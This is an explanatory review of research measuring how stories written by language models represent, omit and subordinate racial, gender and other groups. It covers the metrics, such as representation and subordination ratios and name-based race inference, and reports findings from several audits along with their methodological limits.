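# Agency and role asymmetries for social groups in stories written by language models

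## Background: what is measured in stories, and why

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write stories on request. People use them to draft fiction, prepare teaching material and make up bedtime stories for children. Researchers have begun to examine how these stories portray social groups: who appears, who takes charge, and who waits for help.

A model asked to "Write a short story about a student who gets help before a chemistry exam" might reply with this plot. Elena has failed two practice papers and is afraid to tell her mother. Mark, the best student in the class, sits down beside her, sketches the reaction on a napkin and makes her try again. On Friday she passes. The request didn't specify the characters' names or genders. The model chose them, gave Mark the knowledge and Elena the problem, and described Elena's feelings but none of Mark's thoughts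 or feelings. Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, make the same point about a request for a story on saving money. The request names only a topic, and the model fills in the protagonist, the protagonist's age, the problem and the person who solves it.

Neither the story about Elena nor the same story with Mark failing chemistry is a problem by itself. A problem arises if the Elenas need tutoring in nine stories out of ten. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (Dev, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes stereotyping and the erasure of groups, which become apparent only across many outputs, from an insulting remark, which can hurt immediately. The studies therefore use hundreds or thousands of stories.

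### The basic terms

Representational harm is the harm a group suffers from how others portray it or from being left out. Researchers distinguish it from allocational harm, which is the denial of a job, loan or service. A model that makes every surgeon a man and every nurse a woman denies nobody a job, but its stories present men as the natural holders of authority. A common definition of representational harm covers systems that show some groups less favourably, demean them or fail to recognise that they exist. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) quotes this definition from earlier work by Su Lin Blodgett.

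Corvi and colleagues object that people use "harm" sometimes for what a system does and sometimes for its effects on people. They draw on speech act theory, the branch of philosophy that treats speaking as a way of doing things, to separate the purpose of an utterance from its effects. On their account, an output does representational harm when it entrenches a harmful social hierarchy, and this happens as soon as the system produces the output, whether or not any reader's beliefs change later. That last claim is open to doubt. Counting who tutors whom establishes a pattern in texts, but calling the pattern harmful requires a moral argument or evidence from readers.

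Omission means that a group appears in stories less often than a stated comparison would suggest. If a thousand chemistry stories each feature one student, and ten of those students come from a group that makes up a tenth of the population, the group is missing about ninety characters. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* that nobody can establish erasure without an alternative, explicit or not, in which the missing thing is present. They also ask researchers to state what the text should reflect. A summary can be checked against its original, since it can only omit what the original contained. An open story request has no original, so researchers have to choose a standard and argue for it. For example, a model that gives men two-thirds of leading roles underrepresents women relative to the census, but it might match the novels in a public library.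 *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) counts both under-exposure and over-exposure of a group as representational harms.

Subordination means that a group's characters fill the lower role in a relationship more often than the higher one, such as the struggling student, the patient or the client. Elena has the lower role in relation to Mark. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) lists a similar harm, demeaning, which casts a group as lower in status and less deserving of respect. Subordination is narrower and easier to count. A patient has a lower role than a surgeon, for example, but can still be fully respected.

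Two ratios turn omission and subordination into numbers. Both come from Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*. The representation ratio is a group's share of characters, $p(g)$, divided by its share in a comparison population, $p^*(g)$:

$$R_{rep} = \frac{p(g)}{p^*(g)}$$

A value below 1 means that the group is under-represented. The subordination ratio is the group's share of subordinate characters divided by its share of dominant ones:

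$$R_{sub} = \frac{p(g \mid \text{subordinate})}{p(g \mid \text{dominant})}$$

A subordination ratio above 1 means that the group appears more often in the subordinate role than in the dominant one. This ratio is only loosely tied to the representation ratio, as an invented example shows. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population, and every story has one tutor and one struggling student. If the group supplies 10% of the tutors and 30% of the struggling students, it accounts for 20% of all characters, so its representation ratio is 1, but its subordination ratio is 3. If it instead supplies 1% of each, its subordination ratio falls to 1 and its representation ratio to 0.05.

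Agency is the degree to which a character decides, acts and changes events. Studies measure it in different ways, so a finding about agency is hard to interpret without knowing the measure. In *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* (2017), Sap, Prasetio and colleagues infer it from verbs. Someone who "determines" things seems more decisive than someone who "experiences" them. They distinguish agency from power, which is a relation between the verb's two participants. In "The firefighter rescued the boy", an example from *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020), the firefighter has high agency because he is active and in control, and he also has more power than the boy. Sojib and colleagues instead measure agency by who resolves the story's central problem. The two approaches can disagree. If a heroine runs, argues and searches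 throughout a story but a neighbour solves the problem, her verbs would indicate high agency, while the plot measure would credit the neighbour.

Communion is the language of warmth, care and relationships, and researchers usually measure it alongside agency. "Elena hugged him and promised to bring soup for his grandmother" is high in communion. Warmth can easily hide a lack of agency. Ageism researchers use the term "benevolent ageism" for treating older adults kindly while assuming that they are less capable. Sojib and colleagues point out that a story can portray an older character positively and still have others make her decisions for her.

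Interiority is the thoughts, feelings, intentions and point of view that a story gives a character, as in "She was afraid to tell her mother." In some studies, the prompts explicitly request it. *Who is feared and who is protected*, an audit of how a current OpenAI model describes migrants, used prompts that each required six sentences on a person's likely emotions, other people's responses and the overall portrayal. Researchers can use this design to compare the emotions a model assigns to different people, but not to learn whose feelings it would have mentioned unprompted.

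Elena's story shows that a character can rank high in one of these qualities and low in another, since she holds the lower role but has the richer inner life. The Bechdel test for films mainly measures presence, by asking whether two named women talk to each other about something other than a man. Disney's *Cinderella* (1950) passes, and its heroine is the protagonist, yet Sap and colleagues found her low in both power and agency when they scored the verbs in its plot summary. A researcher who measures only one of these qualities will miss asymmetries in the others.

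### How researchers obtain and score the stories

An open-ended prompt, such as the chemistry request, names no race, gender or other group. It can reveal omission because the model was free to include anybody, but the stories differ in many ways at once. Matched prompts are pairs of requests that are identical except for one group cue, such as "daughter" and "son". They isolate the effect of the cue and need no census, because the stories from the two prompts are compared with each other. They cannot reveal omission, because the researcher has put the group into the story. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) states the norm behind many such designs, which is that where a request leaves preferences open, changing the gender of the child the story is for should not systematically narrow its activities, abilities or roles.

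Researchers who use open-ended prompts infer a character's race or gender from an identity proxy, a textual cue such as a first name or pronoun. In English, pronouns indicate gender fairly well, but names are weaker evidence of race or origin. A character named Elena, for example, could be Mexican, Greek or Russian.

Many of the scores are lexical measures, which count words from a list or estimate the connotations of single words. They are easy to run and repeat, but the human judgements behind them are not very reliable. Sap and colleagues paid three online workers per verb to label about 2,000 verbs for agency and 1,700 for power. They showed the verbs with placeholders ("X rescued Y") so that a character's gender could not influence the labels. Agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, was 0.27 for agency and 0.34 for power. Workers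 rarely gave opposite labels, and most disagreements were between "moderate" and one of the extremes. An average over thousands of verbs can still be useful despite this much noise, but a score for one character in one short story is probably unreliable.

### Base models, safety-tuned assistants and the floor effect

The kind of model that wrote the stories also matters. A base model is trained only to predict how a text continues, using an enormous quantity of writing. Given the chemistry request, it may write a story, or it may add another exercise as if the request came from a worksheet. A safety-tuned assistant is a base model that its developer has trained further, in a stage called post-training, to be helpful and to avoid offensive output. Nearly everyone who asks a chatbot for a story today gets it from such an assistant.

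This extra training plausibly affects some asymmetries far more than others. A rater can easily spot a slur in a single answer and penalise it, but no rater would mark down the story about Elena. The training may also introduce new patterns. In *We Don't Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund studied narratives in Swedish and English and found that models often treat dominant identities as the default, and that safety features may treat talk of identity itself as inappropriate. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) found large differences in how models assign gender to talking animals, even between two models from the same developer. They suspect that post-training causes these differences, but could not rule out the original training data or the models' design.

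The same training creates a measurement problem that statisticians call a floor effect, in which a measure reads near zero for every system under test and so cannot tell them apart or show change. For example, a count of hostile words in stories from five polite assistants could be zero for all five. The count would be accurate, but it would give no information about who tutors whom in those stories. Floor effects depend on the systems as well as the measure, so the same word list might separate a set of base models quite well.

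### A working definition of dehumanisation

Dehumanisation means perceiving or treating people as less than fully human, for example by denying them human traits or a human mind. Dev and colleagues describe it as casting a group as "others" and removing the signs of shared humanity, including emotions, agency and intelligence. A portrayal can be low in agency without being dehumanising. Elena depends on Mark, but she has a mother, a fear and a bad week behind her, and readers would still see her as fully human. Dev and colleagues warn that measurement suffers when researchers conflate different harms. In their scheme, dehumanisation always contributes to disparagement, the message that a group is worth less, but much disparagement involves no dehumanisation. If "dehumanising" covers the absent character, the tutored one and the one whom a narrator likens to vermin, nobody can tell from a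 high score what the stories contain or what a developer ought to change. The boundary is still not perfectly sharp, because Dev and colleagues allow that leaving a group out can tacitly express dehumanisation, and psychological theories differ over which human qualities are at stake.

### How the research developed

The tools for measuring agency and power in text predate the stories written by language models. *Connotation Frames* (2015) introduced a scheme for recording what a verb implies about the people it links, including the writer's attitude towards them and their mental states. Sap and colleagues added power and agency to the scheme and applied it to 772 film scripts. Other researchers applied verb scores to Wikipedia and, in *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020), to writing about LGBTQ people.

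Audits of stories written by language models followed in 2021. *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference* (2021) ran stories from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, through software that infers unstated motives and reactions, because bias in a story may not show in its wording. *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories* (Lucy and Bamman, 2021) audited GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2. It took single sentences about main characters from 402 works of contemporary fiction, had GPT-3 continue each one five times, and compared the results with how the books continued. Because GPT-3 completed text, each prompt was an opening line that already contained a named character.

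By 2024, studies usually examined chatbots that answer requests. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) compared stories by GPT-3.5 with stories that Reddit users had written from the same prompts. Shieh and colleagues used open-ended requests on a large scale and added race and sexual orientation to a field that had dealt mostly with gender. Later, *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) examined roughly 150,000 children's stories from five models, Finkley and colleagues studied animal characters, and Sojib and colleagues studied old age.

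Over the same years, mainstream testing of language models for bias moved from word associations to automatic scores for sentiment, toxicity and the regard a text shows for a group. Sojib and colleagues argue that such scores miss harms that lie in a text's assumptions about a person, because the language can be neutral or even kind. This raises two questions for every study of this sort. Do story-level measures still detect something when counts of hostile words are near zero? If so, is it dehumanisation or a different harm?

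## Who appears when the prompt names no group

Shieh and colleagues wrote 100 open-ended prompts to find out which groups appear by default. Between August and November 2023, they ran each prompt 1,000 times on each of five models (ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2), producing 500,000 stories of at most 100 words. Every prompt specified "American" characters, so the characters can reasonably be compared with the US population.

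The prompts cover 50 situations: 15 school subjects, 15 occupations and 20 scenes between partners, friends or siblings. Each situation has two versions. In one, a character depends on another, as when a star student mentors a struggling one. The neutral version has no such dependence and describes, for example, a student "who excels in history class" or two siblings who go shopping together. The results on omission all come from the neutral version.

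The neutral prompts about school and work nearly always describe someone competent or successful, such as an athlete who wins a tournament. A group missing from these stories might still appear in stories that aren't about success. Shieh and colleagues found that minority characters became much more common when a prompt included somebody who needed help.

### From a first name to a race

About nine in ten responses identified characters by first name alone, and the US Census publishes data only on surnames. Shieh and colleagues turned instead to Florida's voter registration records, in which 27.4 million people state their own race. A crude method would assign each name to its most common race, so that every John counts as White and every Maria as Latine, the study's gender-neutral word for Hispanic or Latino. That would miss everyone whose name does not fit the pattern. The researchers used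 fractional counting, which splits each character among the races. For each name, they calculated the proportion of its bearers who belong to a given race:

$$\ell_{race}(name) = \frac{p(name, race)}{p(name)}$$

A race's share of the characters is the average of these proportions over all $n$ characters:

$$p(race) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_{race}(name_i)$$

88.0% of people named John are White, so each John in a story adds 0.88 to the count of White characters and 0.12 to the other groups combined. Each Maria adds 0.723 to the Latine count. The neutral classroom stories contained 5,915 Johns and 550 Marias, so the Johns add about 5,205 White characters and the Marias about 398 Latine ones. But the Johns also add about 710 characters to groups other than White, which is more than the total number of Marias. A minority's measured share can therefore come largely from the small fractions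 that common English names contribute.

Florida's records have no category for Middle Eastern or North African people, and they merge Pacific Islanders with Asians. For these two groups, the researchers used about 706,000 Wikipedia biographies of living people and treated country of origin as a stand-in for race.

### Who was missing in 2023

White characters made up between 71.0% of the cast (ChatGPT 3.5, classroom stories) and 84.1% (PaLM 2, relationship stories), compared with a census figure of 58.9%. No other group exceeded 13.2%, the share of Latine characters in Claude 2.0's relationship stories. Shieh and colleagues also calculated each group's median representation ratio across the five models. For White characters, the ratio ranged from 1.25 in classroom stories to 1.34 in workplace stories. For minority groups, it ranged from 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African characters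 to 0.66 for Pacific Islanders, both in workplace stories.

The ratio of 0.66 for Pacific Islanders is misleading. The models produced almost no names with more than a 24% likelihood of belonging to a Pacific Islander, so a reader would hardly ever have recognised such a character. Pacific Islanders are about 0.4% of the US population, so a ratio of 0.66 corresponds to roughly 0.26% of characters, and small likelihoods spread across common names can add up to that. A keyword search of all 500,000 stories, which doesn't depend on names, found no character described as "Native Hawaiian", "Pacific Islander" or "lesbian", three described as "transgender" and nine as "gay". "Native American" appeared 109 times, but 68 of those were historical topics for a class to study. The search is crude, because a hundred-word story rarely labels anyone's identity, but it suggests that the ratios understate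 the omission of the smallest groups.

Florida's voter rolls account for some, but not most, of the over-representation of White characters. The state's voters are 63.9% White, so a model that drew names at random from the rolls would score about 1.08 for White characters. The ratio of 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African characters isn't comparable with the others. The census had no such category, so the researchers used the group's share of the Wikipedia biographies, about 3.8%, as the baseline. Those biographies cover the whole world, whereas the stories are about Americans.

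Newer models have replaced all five, so these percentages may not hold for current chatbots. The more recent studies in this section examine gender, repeated names, or stories whose prompts ask for an ethnicity. None measures characters' race when the prompt doesn't specify it.

### How far a name can stand in for a person

Fractional counting assumes that fictional Johns have the same mix of races as Florida's Johns. Some Johns in Florida are Black, but the method doesn't show that a model has ever written a John whom readers would take to be Black. The fractions describe voters, and a character with a common name and no other cues has no stated race. Shieh and colleagues defend the method by citing research on hiring and search advertising, which found that people with names associated with a racial group received different treatment. This research supports the use of distinctive names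 such as Jamal or Juan more than it supports counting an eighth of every John as Black.

The method also ignores whatever else the story reveals. One Claude 2.0 story introduces Maria as a student who recently moved from Mexico, but her score is 0.723, the same as for a Maria whose story gives no background.

The name data also come from a single US state, Florida. The racial make-up of Florida's voters is fairly close to that of the US population, within 4.6 percentage points for every group, but the racial mix of people with a given name can differ in other states. The racial categories are broad, so a cast with many Indian characters and no Chinese ones would get the same score for Asian characters as the reverse.

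### When a few names fill most of the stories

Each of the 75,000 neutral workplace stories has one main character to score, and in 20,038 of them, more than a quarter, that character is named Sarah or John. The whole collection contains about 612,000 named characters but only 2,928 different first names.

Newer models also repeat themselves, although with different names. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four small models available in April 2026: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from the Allen Institute for AI. They used minimal prompts, such as "Write a story". Elias appeared in 26.5% of the stories, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. Just over half contained a lighthouse. At least one of just 11 words, including these three names, appeared in 88.3% of the stories.

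This makes a racial share hard to interpret. If a model gave every hero the same name, and that name's bearers were 59% White, 19% Latine and 14% Black, as in the US population, fractional counting would make the cast look perfectly representative even though every story had the same hero. And if an update changed a model's most common name from John to Maria, the Latine share could jump by many percentage points without the characters becoming any more varied. A thousand stories from one prompt are therefore much weaker evidence than a thousand separate choices of character would be. They measure precisely what the model does with that prompt, but they may be a poor guide to the next prompt or the next version of the model.

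One remedy is to report a racial share together with a measure of how concentrated the names are. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, use the probability that two characters drawn at random have the same name. If name $i$ occurs $c_i$ times among $N$ characters, this probability is

$$SR = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

Researchers generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in four languages. Without any countermeasures, the probability that two names matched averaged 7.3%, about what 14 equally common names would produce. The researchers then had the models write stories with blanks for the names, propose several sets of names, and fill the blanks from a set with few overused ones. This reduced the probability to 0.4%. The method makes names more varied but doesn't ensure that more groups appear, since a thousand different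 names could all belong to one group.

The same study also shows that names may be getting worse as a proxy for race. About 31% of all characters in the study had no proper name, only a role such as "the detective". Only 52.2% of the named characters in the English stories had a first name on the US baby-name list the researchers used. Common names missing from the list included Elowen and Eira, which sound like names from fantasy novels. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues told the models to avoid the 20 names they used most, the share of real names fell to 20.2%, as the models replaced familiar names with invented ones. By contrast, Shieh and colleagues matched 99.98% of their named characters to a real person's name. Part of this difference could come from the lists, because Florida's voter rolls include nearly 450,000 first names, many of them rare. But even if two or three voters are named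 Elowen, their race is poor evidence of how readers picture a character with that name.

Hamilton and Mimno found evidence that the books and websites models learn from do not fully explain the default characters. The name Elias is about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. The models' favourite words were also rare in the training data of OLMo 3, which are public. Of 78,958 stories used in its post-training, only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. The share was higher in the later stages, which teach a model to prefer some answers over others. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that this training steers models towards inoffensive stories and away from adult content and copyrighted characters, but they did not test that. If a few thousand examples can shape the default story this strongly, a group's absence from the stories is weak evidence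 of its absence from the training data.

### Gender in stories about people

In the neutral stories that Shieh and colleagues collected, women and girls were slightly over-represented, with a median ratio of 1.07 between their share of characters and their share of people in a census survey. The ratio for characters with non-binary pronouns was 0.10. They made up less than 0.5% of characters in every model's stories except those by ChatGPT 3.5, where they reached 3.9% in classroom stories, compared with 1.7% of people in the survey. More than 97% of the romantic couples were a man and a woman. The ratio was 0.28 for couples of two women and 0.04 for couples of two non-binary people.

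Errors by the software that extracted the pronouns could account for some of this. The original version found only 80.4% of gender references and often confused singular "they" with plural "they". The researchers retrained it on 150 hand-labelled stories, with a focus on such cases, and it then found 97.0%. A small undercount may remain, but it can't explain a ratio of 0.10. The method still can't identify transgender characters, because it records a trans woman whom the story calls "she" the same way as any other woman.

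In children's stories, by contrast, most models tested used more male words than female ones. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) introduced StereoBias-Stories, a dataset of 148,082 short stories from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three versions of DeepSeek-R1. The basic prompt asked only for a simple story that a child can understand. The researchers counted the gendered words in each story using a list of 14,255 terms, including names such as Patrick and words such as "madame". They subtracted the female share of these words from the male share, so 0 means balance and 1 means that every gendered word is male. GPT-4o's average gap was 0.43, meaning about 72% of the gendered words were male. Three other models had gaps between 0.39 and 0.47. The smallest DeepSeek model was close to balance at −0.06, but human raters also gave its stories the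 lowest marks for quality.

The prompts for the other stories also asked for one, two or six attributes, drawn from 25 personality traits and three types of ending. Psychological research associates most of the traits with men or with women. Adding one attribute reduced GPT-4o's gap to 0.28 and the larger DeepSeek models' gaps to 0.23 and 0.15. In all the models except the smallest, stereotypically feminine traits shifted the words towards women and stereotypically masculine traits shifted them towards men. The agreement was only moderate, as the shift matched the psychological literature in 60.1% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

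It's less clear why adding an attribute reduces the male majority. The bare prompt may produce a stock hero, often a boy, and any further detail may make the model less likely to default to him. That would fit the findings on names, but the StereoBias-Stories study did not test it. Its measure also doesn't show who leads a story. A story about a girl looking for her brother Patrick could easily contain more male words than female ones.

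### Gender in stories about animals

Animals give a model more freedom, since a talking bear can be "he", "she", "it" or just "the bear". Finkley and colleagues asked six models to continue lines such as "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving, …". They collected 23,800 continuations of up to three sentences, covering seven animals and four settings. Only 2.2% referred to the animal as female, while 40.6% used masculine pronouns. In the remaining 57.2%, the models called the animal "it" or repeated its name. Neither the setting nor the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made much difference overall. More than half of the female animals were cats, while bears were female in only eight of 3,400 stories.

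Finkley and colleagues compared the models with 1,327 people who had continued the same line in an earlier survey. Those people made 13.4% of the animals female. The survey used only the river setting, and in the models' river stories 2.8% of the animals were female. The models were therefore about one-fifth as likely as the human writers to choose a female animal. The human writers were readers of *The Pudding*, an online data journalism magazine, and may not be typical of the public or of children's authors.

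The table gives the results as percentages of stories. The last column is calculated from the two before it and leaves out animals without a gender.

| Writer | "It" or animal's name | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3 | 11.5 | 3.2 | 22 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 40.2 | 2.8 | 7 |
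| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6 | 62.7 | 1.7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| All six models, river only | 65.6 | 31.6 | 2.8 | 8 |
| Human writers, river only | 46.7 | 39.8 | 13.4 | 25 |

GPT-5.1 is newer than GPT-4o but made far more of its animals male, so newer models from the same developer aren't necessarily more balanced. Finkley and colleagues did not run the same test with human characters, for whom the figures may differ. They chose animals partly because earlier research found more gender bias in books about animals than in books about people, and partly because they expected developers had paid less attention to animal stories.

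### Neutrality as omission

Finkley and colleagues argue that gender-neutral characters, such as a bear called "it", can erase women and girls, even though they may seem fair because they favour neither gender. In the river stories, the models used masculine pronouns about a fifth less often than the human writers did, but feminine pronouns almost four-fifths less often. If avoiding gender had reduced both equally, about 25% of the models' gendered animals would still have been female, but only 8% were. A parent who reads ten of these stories to a child will probably find several male heroes, many heroes without a gender and no female heroes.

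Among these six models, those that avoided gender more often didn't consistently have a lower share of female animals, which complicates the argument. OLMo 3 avoided gender most often, yet 22% of its gendered animals were female, close to the human figure. Mistral Medium also avoided gender in most stories, but nearly all of its gendered animals were male. GPT-5.1 avoided gender least often, and its gendered animals were almost as heavily male as Mistral Medium's. Neutrality becomes a form of omission when a model applies it to one group more than another. Finkley and colleagues can only speculate that developers introduced neutrality as a safeguard against bias.

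Neutral language did little to include non-binary characters in these stories. Only two of the 23,800 used "they" for a single character, and one of those characters was a human in a minor role.

Race raises a similar problem. No one can accuse a story of favouring one group if it gives no clue to anyone's race, and a name such as Elowen makes such stories easy to write. Some readers may picture an undescribed hero as someone like themselves, while others may assume the hero is White. Studies of texts can't establish which happens more often.

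### Census, fiction or equal shares

Shieh and colleagues chose the census as their standard because they wanted to know whether models make existing inequalities worse. They considered comparing the characters in each occupation with its workforce, but decided against it because existing inequalities already shape who works in each occupation. If few women become software developers, for example, stories in which few developers are women would meet a workforce standard.

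The choice of comparison population can change the result considerably. White characters made up 71.0% of the cast in ChatGPT 3.5's classroom stories, which is 1.21 times the White share of the census population but 1.57 times the White share of public school pupils (45.3%). For workplace stories, comparing with the workforce has the opposite effect. The median ratio of 1.34 corresponds to a cast that is about 79% White, and official statistics list 77% of US workers as White, so the over-representation almost disappears. This comparison understates the over-representation, however, because the workforce statistics include many Hispanic people in the White category, whereas the study counts them separately.

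Comparing a model's stories with human fiction can show whether the model is worse than the authors it might replace, and Lucy and Bamman made this comparison for GPT-3. But human fiction can be biased too. Finkley and colleagues cite research on twentieth-century children's books which found that the share of female characters rose steadily among humans but stagnated among animals. A model that matched those books exactly would be no worse than their authors, but its stories for children would still have very few female animals.

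A third standard is equal shares. For men and women, this is nearly the same as the census standard, but for race the two differ sharply. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (Dimgba, Oba and colleagues, 2025) sets a target of 25% each for characters of European, African, Hispanic or Latino, and Asian or Pacific descent. A model that met this target would have a representation ratio of about 0.42 for White characters and 1.84 for Black characters by the census standard. The target also depends on how researchers draw the categories. Dimgba and colleagues place Middle Eastern characters in the Asian and Pacific group. Shieh and colleagues use seven groups, so each group's equal share would be 14%.

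Even so, there is a good argument for giving small groups more than their census share. Native Americans and Alaska Natives are 1.3% of the US population. If a model followed the census exactly, a Native American child who asked for ten stories, each with one hero, would have an 88% chance of seeing no Native American hero. Dimgba and colleagues give a related argument for equal shares, which they say give under-represented groups visibility and counteract stereotypes.

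### Using a model's own explanations to change the cast

Dimgba and colleagues also tested a way to bring the cast closer to equal shares, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo to write stories about professionals in 25 groups of occupations. Their basic prompt asked for 24 stories at once and required each character to have an ethnicity and a gender. The model could choose which ones, but the prompt explicitly raised identity, unlike those that Shieh and colleagues used. The casts were very different from those of 2023. Characters of Asian or Pacific descent were the most over-represented, and those of African and Hispanic or Latino descent were under-represented compared with the 25% target. The two studies used different models and categories, so the wording of the prompt may not be the only reason. A model writing 24 stories in one reply can also balance its cast as it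 goes, which it can't do when 24 people each ask for one story.

The researchers first counted the genders and ethnicities in a batch of stories. They then showed the model these counts and asked it to explain them. Claude, for instance, replied that Western media often portray White and Asian people in management. Finally, they asked for new stories with an equal and balanced cast and included the model's explanation in the prompt. For comparison, they also ran a prompt that asked for balance without any explanation.

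Asking the models for gender balance had mixed results. Women already made up 51.5% of the characters under the basic prompt in all three models, so there was little left to correct overall. Dimgba and colleagues therefore measured how many of the 25 occupational groups had exactly 12 women and 12 men. This is a strict measure, since a group with 13 women and 11 men counts as unbalanced. Claude's share of balanced groups rose from 44% with the basic prompt to 64% with a plain request for balance and 84% with the explanation. Llama's share was 84% with the plain request and 68% with the explanation. GPT-4 Turbo's share fell from 40% to 32% when it received its explanation.

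For ethnicity, the researchers used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the actual and target shares:

$$TVD = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |O_i - T_i|$$

Here $O_i$ is a group's observed share and $T_i$ is its target share. The result is the proportion of characters who would have to belong to a different group for the cast to meet the target. For GPT-4 Turbo, this proportion fell only from 23.5% to 20.3%. The shares of combined gender and ethnicity groups, such as Hispanic women, improved more clearly in the other two models. Claude's shares for these groups ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 times the target with the plain request for balance, and from 0.7 to 1.3 times the target with the explanation.

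It's doubtful that the explanations caused this last improvement. The prompt with the explanation also included an instruction to balance genders "within each ethnicity", which the plain request for balance did not. Claude may simply have followed the more precise instruction. A model's account of why it wrote a certain cast is also not a reliable record of the cause. Dimgba and colleagues treat the explanations as texts that may reveal patterns, and they don't attribute human-like reasoning to the models. To find out whether the explanations help, researchers would need to run the more precise instruction with and without them.

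## Who is placed in the lower role when the prompt sets up a hierarchy

Many groups that rarely appeared in the neutral stories appeared much more often when the prompt called for a character who needed help. Shieh and colleagues call these prompts "power-laden" because they pair a dominant character with a subordinate one. For example, a neutral prompt asks for an American student who excels in math class, while its power-laden version asks for "an American star student who mentors a struggling student in math class". The five models wrote 250,000 stories from the power-laden prompts and chose who filled the two roles in each.

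All 15 classroom prompts follow this pattern. The 15 workplace prompts are more varied: most of the subordinate characters are patients, clients, trainees or new employees, but others include a fan getting an autograph, a thief caught by a cashier and a customer buying insurance. In the 20 relationship prompts, one person pays the bill, hands out chores, teaches a skill or makes a major decision for a partner, friend or sibling. "Subordinate" therefore covers very different positions, including a critically ill patient and a friend whose dinner is paid for. The classroom results are the easiest to interpret because the two roles are always the same.

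### From counts to ratios

Each classroom story has one star and one struggling student, so a name's subordination ratio is roughly the number of struggling students with that name divided by the number of stars with it. For Maria, this is 13,580 / 364, or about 37. The table gives the counts for eight names across all five models. The percentages are the likelihood that a person with the name belongs to the group, estimated from voter records or, for Ahmed, Wikipedia biographies.

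| Name | Most likely group | Star student | Struggling student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | Latine (72.3%) | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Juan | Latine (86.9%) | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |
| Jamal | Black (73.4%) | 40 | 211 | 5.3 |
| Amari | Black (86.4%) | 1,251 | 2 | 0.002 |
| Priya | Asian (68.2%) | 52 | 21 | 0.40 |
| Ahmed | Middle Eastern or North African (71.2%) | 0 | 134 | undefined |
| Sarah | White (83.1%) | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.54 |
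| John | White (88.0%) | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.57 |

Maria was the struggling student in 18% of the 75,000 stories but the star in only 0.5%. The ratio of her appearances in the lower role to those in the higher role was smaller in the other settings, at 12 in workplace stories and 1.6 in relationship stories.

A high ratio can arise because a group appears too often in the lower role or too rarely in the higher one. Maria and Juan together account for 21% of the struggling students, and other Latine names would raise that figure somewhat. In US public schools, 28.5% of pupils are Hispanic, so 21% is not obviously too high. But Maria and Juan account for only 0.5% of the stars, so their high ratios are largely due to the near-absence of Latine stars. If a developer only stopped a model from writing about struggling Marias, the stories would subordinate Latine characters less often but also leave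 them out more often.

### A ratio for distinctive names

The ratio is harder to calculate for a whole racial group. Under fractional counting, each of the thousands of characters named John or Sarah adds a small fraction to every minority group's count. Together, these fractions could hide what happens to characters whose names clearly suggest a minority background.

Shieh and colleagues therefore introduced the median racialized subordination ratio. They first select characters of one gender, using pronouns and titles, and then keep only the names whose likelihood of belonging to a given race exceeds a threshold $t$. They calculate the ratio for every whole-number threshold from 1% to 100% and take the median:

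$$R_{mrs} = \underset{1 \le t \le 100}{\mathrm{median}}\; \frac{s_t}{d_t}$$

Here $s_t$ and $d_t$ are the group's shares of the subordinate and dominant characters of that gender, counting only names above the threshold.

For Latina characters, the name Maria is included at a threshold of 60% but excluded at 80%, while names such as Ana (83.0%) are included at both. Using the median avoids having to choose one arbitrary cut-off for a "distinctive" name. But at high thresholds few names remain for most minority groups, so a single frequently used name can determine the result.

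### Which groups filled the lower role

The researchers calculated this ratio for four minority groups (Asian, Black, Latine, and Middle Eastern or North African), two genders, three settings and five models, which gives 120 combinations. The minority group was subordinate in 104 (87%). White characters were subordinate in one of 30 combinations.

Gender also mattered, with women and girls generally dominant in classroom stories and subordinate in workplace stories. White women and girls were dominant in every model's classroom stories, with a median ratio of 0.25, so their share of the stars was about four times their share of the struggling students. White men were dominant in every model's workplace stories, with a median ratio of 0.69. White women, White men or both were dominant in every combination of model and setting, and no other racial group was dominant as consistently.

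Amari is the clearest exception to the racial pattern, but every star student with that name came from PaLM 2, as did every star student named Priya. In workplace stories, Priya was subordinate 490 times and never dominant.

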